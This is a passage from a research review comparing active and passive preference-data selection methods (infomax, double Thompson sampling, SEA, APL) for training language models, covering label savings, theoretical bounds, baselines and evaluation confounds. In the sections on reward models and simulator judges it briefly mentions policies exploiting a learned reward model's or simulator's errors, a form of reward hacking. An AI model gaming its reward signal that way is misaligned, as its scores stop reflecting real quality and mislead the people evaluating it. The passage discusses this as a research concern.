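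| A wide range of rewards makes learning much harder | SE-POPO beat XPO by 0.3 to 1.9 points in one study, which didn't vary the range. | Untested |

APL's poor results don't contradict the theory, because APL doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty and has no comparable guarantee. XPO's results are more of a problem, because XPO has a strong theorem yet didn't clearly beat passive training even when Liu and colleagues ran it fully online. This may be because the reference models already wrote reasonably good responses for these tasks, so the situation XPO is designed for hardly arose.

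In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, both infomax and double Thompson sampling produced worse policies than random pairs. The theorems assume that the learner finds the policy or reward function that best fits its objective, so an informative label always helps. But in practice DPO takes a limited number of gradient steps, and the contrast between two responses can matter more than how much the label reveals.

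Theory predicts a saving that grows with data, as in the thousandfold projection by Asghari and colleagues, only if the active method improves at a faster rate than the passive one. If the active method's shortfall shrinks as $1/n$ after $n$ labels and the passive method's as $1/\sqrt n$, the number of labels the passive method needs is proportional to the square of the number the active method needs. That exponent of 2 is close to the roughly 2.2 implied by the projection. But there is no theorem showing that the methods Asghari and colleagues tested have those two rates, and under KL regularization greedy sampling can reach the $1/n$ rate too.

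The evidence is mixed on whether exploration bonuses help more when good responses are rare. Li and colleagues' bonus helped most on difficult mathematics, but DEPO's helped least on the hardest coding problems. When correct programs are extremely rare, a bonus may not produce enough of them to learn from. A better test would vary how often the reference model writes good responses while keeping everything else the same, as Tajwar and colleagues did when they studied fresh data.

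Detecting the exponential failure would require a task whose best response is known in advance. On an ordinary chat benchmark, a policy's learning curve levels off in the same way whether the policy found a much better response or missed it.

Regularization would be easier to test. Researchers could run the same active and passive methods at several values of $\beta$ and check whether the difference shrinks as $\beta$ grows. The frozen-model experiment suggests that the difference might not disappear completely. Double Thompson sampling saved many labels there, even though picking the best of 100 samples can make a response at most 100 times as likely, the same limit that a KL penalty with $\beta\approx0.22$ would impose on rewards between 0 and 1. But the greedy-sampling theorem doesn't cover best-of-100 selection.

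### Why the rank of infomax changed

Infomax performed far worse than double Thompson sampling in the February 2024 experiment. But in SEA that November, a closely related disagreement rule produced a better final policy than double Thompson sampling. Asghari and colleagues then used infomax in 2026 without testing double Thompson sampling.

The distinction between low regret and a good final policy explains only part of this. Double Thompson sampling was designed for low regret, and Liu and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling can be slow to identify the best arm, because it may keep trying responses already rated good with high confidence instead of others that could be better. But both 2024 experiments scored the finished system, so this weakness should have lowered double Thompson sampling's score in both.

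The reversal probably has more to do with what the labels had to teach.

| Experiment | What learned from the labels | What the labels needed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Gemini Nano, 2024 | A reward model that picks the best of 100 responses | Accurate scores for the strongest candidates |
| SEA, 2024 | An ensemble, and a policy trained by DPO | Useful contrasts between responses |
| Gemma, 2026 | A reward model that scores responses for reinforcement learning | Accurate scores for both the best and the worst candidates |

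Double Thompson sampling mostly compares likely winners, so it suits the frozen-model task best.

A tuning result from the frozen-model experiment fits this account. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 gradient steps per round and found that infomax benefited from more steps, while the other methods eventually overfitted. Infomax's labels may have contained more for the reward model to learn, though much of it didn't help identify the best response.

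The candidates also differed. Infomax could choose among 4,950 pairs per prompt in the frozen-model experiment, but only 120 in the Gemma experiment. A policy that learns will also gradually stop writing the kinds of poor responses that a frozen model keeps producing, so more of the ensemble's disagreement will be about responses worth comparing. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test both rules with a frozen policy and with a learning one, keeping the number of candidates the same.

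### Why the bounds don't predict the size of the saving

The theorems give upper limits on regret that hold even for very difficult problems, and those limits can be far above the regret seen in practice. For example, with 100 arms in a fixed ranking, where the better of any two wins 60% of the time, the logarithmic terms in Wu and Liu's bound add up to about 13 million after 30,000 comparisons, even with the smallest allowed constants. The actual regret can't exceed 30,000, because each comparison adds at most 1.

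The bound for XPO is even looser for a large language model. If an 8-billion-parameter model stores each parameter in 16 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible policies is about 89 billion. With $R_{\max}=V_{\max}=1$ and a target error of 0.1, the formula gives about $2\times10^{15}$ labels, before including $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and the other logarithms. By comparison, Xie and colleagues' policy improved substantially with 60,000 labels.

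Dividing one such bound by another doesn't give the label-efficiency ratio, because one can be much looser than the other. At $\beta=0.1$, the bound for greedy sampling contains a factor of about 22,000 that is absent from Zhao and colleagues' bound for optimism. That factor may come from the method of proof, or from problems much harder than any that researchers have tested.

Many bounds also describe the worst prompt, whereas a win rate is an average over many prompts. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticizes earlier guarantees for this reason. Its own bound depends on the true difference in reward between the responses in each pair, so it adapts to the difficulty of a particular dataset. Researchers normally don't know these differences in advance, but they do when the oracle is a reward model. They could then calculate a predicted saving for a fixed pool and a simple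 linear reward model, and compare it with the measured one. The theory doesn't yet include a similar calculation for a policy whose responses keep changing.

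## How much of the gain comes from on-policy data?

Bandit theory doesn't predict the size of the saving in labels, so only experiments can show how much of it comes from on-policy data and how much from exploration. The ideal experiment compares offline training, online training on random pairs and online training on chosen pairs. Liu et al. and Asghari et al. both ran all three, but they plot the results as curves and don't list how many labels each method needed to reach the same win rate.

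Shi and colleagues' test of mixed samplers separates the effect of on-policy data more clearly, though it measures the gain in win-rate points instead of labels. On-policy data produced between two thirds and five sixths of the sampler's gain over pairs from the reference model. Their sampler makes responses differ without estimating uncertainty, so a rule that estimates it with an ensemble might contribute a larger share.

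### What each experiment held equal

A study isolates the effect of exploration if its passive and active arms differ only in how pairs are chosen. The last column of the table shows whether each study meets this condition.

| Study | Baseline | Policy updated? | Candidates per prompt | Extra training signal | Oracle | Judge | Seeds | Isolates exploration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Offline | Yes | 2 | Labels from a proxy model | 11B preference model | Same | Pooled runs | No, tests freshness |
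| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random pairs | No | 100 | None | Gemini Pro reward model | Same | 5 | Mostly |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Random pairs | Yes | 2, plus 8 to estimate entropy | None | GPT-4 | Same | 9 | Mostly |
| Xie and colleagues | Iterative DPO | Yes | 2 | None | 8B preference model | Public benchmarks | 1 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Offline and passive online | Yes | 20 active, 2 passive | Synthetic labels, active arm only | Skywork | Same | 3 | Only in the ablation, apart from candidates |
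| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pairs | Only after collection | 30, from other models | None | Large language model | Public benchmarks | Noise thresholds | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline and passive online | Yes | 16 in both online arms | Reward-model scores, both online arms | Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model | Same | Not reported | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs | Yes | Several | None | Six reward models and AI judges | Same, plus benchmarks | 3 | Yes |
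| Singhal and colleagues, rerun of SEA | Passive online | Yes | 20 active, 2 passive | Synthetic labels, active arm only | Skywork | Skywork and AlpacaEval | 1 to 3 | No |

In the Gemma experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the active arm used a larger scoring network than the other methods. They report that giving the other methods a similar network didn't improve them, so the network's size is unlikely to explain why information-directed exploration did better. They give no figures for this check.

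The next table compares the savings over random pairs.

| Study | Labels for random pairs ÷ labels for the active method |
|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | About 10, for a reward model with a frozen language model |
| Muldrew and colleagues | At least 1.5 on film reviews |
| Xie and colleagues | Between 1 and 1.5, within the noise |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 5, including synthetic labels |
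| Singhal and colleagues, rerun of SEA | At least 2.8 on the largest model, from single runs |
| Melikidze and colleagues | At least 6 for rules that seek wide quality gaps, no saving for infomax |
| Asghari and colleagues | Somewhere between 1 and 10 |
| Oh and colleagues | No consistent saving |

For a policy that learns online, the best-supported estimate of the gain from active exploration is a factor of about 2 to 5, and it comes from one method, SEA. Asghari and colleagues contrast their own tenfold gain with gains of two to five times in earlier work, but their figure also includes the gain from online training, which SEA's range leaves out.

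### SEA with equal amounts of training

SEA's synthetic labels make its saving harder to interpret, but the scores that Singhal and colleagues report at three checkpoints help to separate the effect of those labels. SEA and passive DPO both train on 128 pairs per update, though SEA gets some of its labels from the ensemble. Comparing them after the same number of updates therefore removes any advantage from additional training pairs.

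The table shows each method's lead over passive DPO in length-controlled AlpacaEval points. COPO, the count-based exploration bonus, is the other active baseline. The checkpoints come after 100, 300 and 500 updates for the two small models and after 100, 200 and 300 for the large one.

| Model | SEA's lead at the three checkpoints | COPO's lead at the three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.4, +0.6, +2.7 | −0.3, +0.3, +2.3 |
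| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0, +1.0, +1.4 | +0.6, +0.3, −0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | +3.6, +2.6, +3.9 | +1.6, −0.3, −1.6 |

SEA leads in eight of the nine comparisons and ties in the other, although the oracle labelled only about 70% of its pairs. On Llama-3-8B, it passed passive training's final score after 12,800 training pairs, while passive training needed more than 25,600 to reach it. SEA therefore needed at most half as many training pairs, including those with synthetic labels, so synthetic labels can't account for its whole advantage. However, the passive scores all come from single runs, and SEA chose from 20 candidates instead of two.

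COPO does not consistently outperform the other methods. Singhal and colleagues had to adapt it to fully online training, so this result is weaker evidence against count-based bonuses than a test in COPO's original setting would be.

### How an early lead can grow

In an online run, training on better pairs improves the policy, which then generates better candidates for the next round. A selection rule can therefore benefit indirectly from on-policy data, even when the passive arm is also online.

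Suppose 1% of the policy's responses to a prompt are excellent. A random pair of responses contains exactly one excellent response about 2% of the time. If training raises the share to 5%, such pairs appear 9.5% of the time, even if the selection rule stays the same. Whichever method reaches 5% first will learn faster from its next labels.

Training against a reward model adds another feedback loop. Tang and colleagues found that their proxy model, trained once on old comparisons, became less accurate as the online policy moved away from that data. In the Gemma experiment, the reward model keeps training on new labels for the current policy's responses, which corrects its errors on them. A more accurate reward model improves the policy's training on unlabelled pairs, which changes the next batch of responses.

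The ratio of passive to active label counts includes these indirect effects. It is a fair measure of how many labels a method saves in practice, but it overstates how much more informative each chosen pair is.

Strong compounding should make the lead grow during training. SEA's lead grows steadily with Qwen but not with either Llama model, and single runs are too noisy to settle the question. Compounding can't explain the saving that Dwaracherla and colleagues found, because they never updated their language model.

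A variation on the shuffled-data control could separate the effects. Researchers would save all the candidates from an active run, in order, and train a second learner on random pairs from the same candidates. If the second learner did almost as well as the active one, most of the gain would come from better candidates. If it did much worse, the choice of pairs would matter more. None of the studies in the table ran this test.

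### Large gradients from uninformative pairs

A pair can improve the policy even when its label reveals almost nothing. With DPO, the average update from comparing responses $A$ and $B$ at the start of training is

$$\beta\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(B\mid x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the oracle prefers $A$. The formula follows from averaging the DPO gradient over the two possible labels while the policy still equals the reference model.

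Suppose every member of an ensemble gives $A$ a 95% chance of beating $B$. For another pair, half the members give the first response an 80% chance and the other half give it 30%, for an average of 55%. Infomax picks the second pair because the members already agree about $A$ and $B$. But if the ensemble's averages are right, the factor $p-\tfrac12$ is 0.45 for $A$ and $B$ and only 0.05 for the disputed pair. Comparing $A$ and $B$ therefore pushes the policy nine times as hard in a consistent direction, before accounting for how much the responses in each pair differ.

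This confound matters most when every labelled pair also trains the policy through DPO. It probably explains why double Thompson sampling improved the policy slowly in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and why wide-gap rules worked in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments even without an uncertainty estimate.

The Gemma experiment is less exposed to this problem, because its policy trains mostly on pairs that the oracle never labelled.

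The advantage of wide gaps may also depend on the oracle. The Gemma simulator draws its labels at random, so labels for nearly equal responses tend to cancel out, while Skywork's deterministic labels do not.

### The cost of extra candidates

The SEA experiments don't give the passive baseline the computation that SEA uses for extra candidates. The baseline could have used it, for example, to train on additional pairs labelled by a reward model.

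The extra computation may still be worthwhile. With Llama-3.2-1B on two processors, Singhal and colleagues' SEA run took about 17 hours longer than passive training but used 18,700 fewer oracle labels. That is about 6.5 extra processor-seconds for each label saved, which costs much less than paying a person for a judgement. *ActiveDPO* makes the same argument for its own selection rule, which requires more computation.

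In the Gemma experiment, both online arms generate 16 responses to each of 128 prompts for every 64 labels they collect, or 32 responses per label, so candidate generation can't explain the difference between them. The information-directed arm also runs the ensemble, which adds well under 5% to the reward model's parameter count.

The offline method generates only about four responses per label, two for the oracle and two for training the policy, but it needs many more labels. At the headline win rate, information-directed exploration needs 20,000 labels and about 640,000 responses, while offline training needs 200,000 labels and about 800,000 responses. In this comparison, the active method saves labels without generating more responses overall.

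### Weak baselines

A passive run that learns slowly or collapses makes the active method look more efficient than it is. In the rerun of SEA on Llama-3.2-1B, passive training scored 8.9 on AlpacaEval with 12,800 labels but finished at 8.8 with 64,000. SEA passed 8.8 with 9,300 labels. Most of the apparent sevenfold difference in labels comes from the passive run's later decline.

Asghari and colleagues took some care over their baselines. They developed all four methods by trial and error and chose settings on 1,000 prompts kept separate from the final evaluation. For the offline method, they used the best checkpoint instead of the last one, which protects its result if performance collapsed late in training.

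However, their offline policy trains on one random pair per prompt, without the affirmative nudge. The online policies get the nudge and train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses. An offline method could use both improvements, because neither requires new labels. If they helped the offline policy, the tenfold saving would shrink, and so would the part attributed to online training. The exploration factor would stay the same, since both online arms already use these improvements.

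### Why two studies from 2026 disagree

The results of Asghari and colleagues differ from those of Oh and colleagues partly because the two groups used different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues compared APL with random pairs from the current policy. But information-directed exploration also beat random online pairs, which APL usually failed to do, so the baselines don't explain the whole disagreement.

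| Possible explanation | Gemma experiment | Test of APL | Support from other experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection signal | Disagreement among 100 reward networks | Policy entropy and implicit-score margin | Good, though indirect |
| Separate reward model | Trains the policy | None | Partial |
| Label budget | 20,000 at the headline win rate | About 10,000 per run | Weak |
| Model size | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion | Weak |
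| Oracle and judge | One simulator | Six reward models and AI judges | Unknown |
| Policy update | Reinforcement learning with a nudge | DPO on a small set of added weights | Unknown |

The selection signal is the most likely explanation. In the SEA experiments, APL had almost no advantage over random pairs at 6.9 billion parameters, while SEA still had a clear one. SEA also used synthetic labels and more candidates, so this comparison doesn't prove that ensemble disagreement caused the difference. Singhal and colleagues offer some further support, since they found that choosing the oracle's prompts by ensemble disagreement worked better than choosing them at random.

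In the Gemma experiment, online training was much less effective without a reward model. This shows that the reward model improved training overall, but not that exploration needs one. SEA, using DPO as its policy update, beat passive training, so exploration can work without reinforcement learning against a reward model, although it may work better with one.

The label budget probably isn't the main reason SEA's and APL's results differ. In the rerun with Llama-3-8B, SEA was already 3.6 points ahead of passive training after 9,300 oracle labels, about as many as each APL run used. APL's lead on film reviews shrank as it used more labels, so a larger budget might not have helped it.

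Model size is also a poor explanation, since SEA beat passive training with models from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model should have been a hard case for exploration if stronger pretraining left less for every selection rule to improve. Oh and colleagues do not establish what would happen above 70 billion parameters.

APL did worse than random pairs with each of the three GPT-5 models as judge. The Gemma result, however, comes from a single simulator, and no experiment shows whether another would give a similar saving.

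The policy updates differ in several ways at once. Oh and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they made four updates per batch of labels. Several of their runs collapsed. Asghari and colleagues used the affirmative nudge to prevent a similar decline. More stable training might help better pairs produce a better policy, but this is a guess.

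A direct test would be to swap the selection rules, running infomax with an ensemble in the online DPO setup and APL's margin rule in the Gemma setup. If infomax did better in both, the selection signal would be the main explanation. If both rules worked only in the Gemma setup, the reward model or the policy update would matter more.

### One simulator as labeller and grader

In most of these experiments, the model that labels the pairs also calculates the final win rate. Oh and colleagues mention a separate evaluation judge in describing their method, but they write in their experimental section that each setting's own judge also measured the win rate.

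A simulator's score reflects both the quality of a response and the simulator's errors. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, and errors account for a fifth of the variance in scores. If a method finds responses with higher scores, then on average a fifth of the improvement in score will come from errors that favour those responses. Evaluating the method with the same simulator won't reveal this, because the simulator will make the same errors again.

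This inflates the win rates but doesn't necessarily change the label-efficiency ratio. The ratio remains correct if errors make up the same fraction of the gain in both arms, because policies with equal win rates then have equal quality. It is wrong only if one method learns the simulator's errors faster than the other. Infomax might do so if it selects unusual responses for labeling, since the simulator may be less reliable on them. But it might also learn the simulator's real preferences more accurately, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

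If a policy trained with a learned reward model starts to exploit that model's errors, its win rate as judged by the oracle falls, as it did for Tang and colleagues. The oracle provides the same check on the Gemma policy, but neither experiment can reveal errors in the oracle itself.

### Independent judges and human labels

SEA's lead over passive training on AlpacaEval is the best evidence that an exploration gain can persist when the judge changes. Length-controlled AlpacaEval ranks models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, where people vote, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But a high correlation across many different models doesn't guarantee that a difference of one or two points between versions of one model would matter to people. SEA also showed no lead over passive training on Arena-Hard.

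The ranking of two methods can depend on the measure. When Oh and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge harmlessness, random pairs gave higher win rates than APL for all three models they tested. But average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points with APL and by 0.1 to 0.5 with random pairs. These benchmarks don't show which policy was more harmless.

None of the online experiments in the table collected labels from people. *ActiveDPO* started from a human-labeled dataset, which had no labels for the policy's new responses. *ActiveDPO* therefore trained a reward model on the human labels and used it both to label the new responses and to measure the final policy's average reward, so the human labels influence the result only indirectly.

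The human evidence covers the two factors separately. Human raters strongly preferred Guo and colleagues' online policies to the offline ones, though an AI model had labelled the online pairs. Melo and colleagues found a saving of about 1.5 times with human labels, but they were training a reward model on data from a fixed pool. Neither experiment measures how many human labels exploration saves when the policy learns online.

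Having people compare the finished policies would be a cheap first step. With 1,000 independent comparisons between an active and a passive policy, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a 55% to 45% preference. If people preferred the active policy after both had used the same number of simulated labels, the gain would probably not come only from fitting the simulator's errors. Measuring how many human labels active exploration saves would still require people to label the pairs during training, with enough comparisons in both arms to trace their learning curves.
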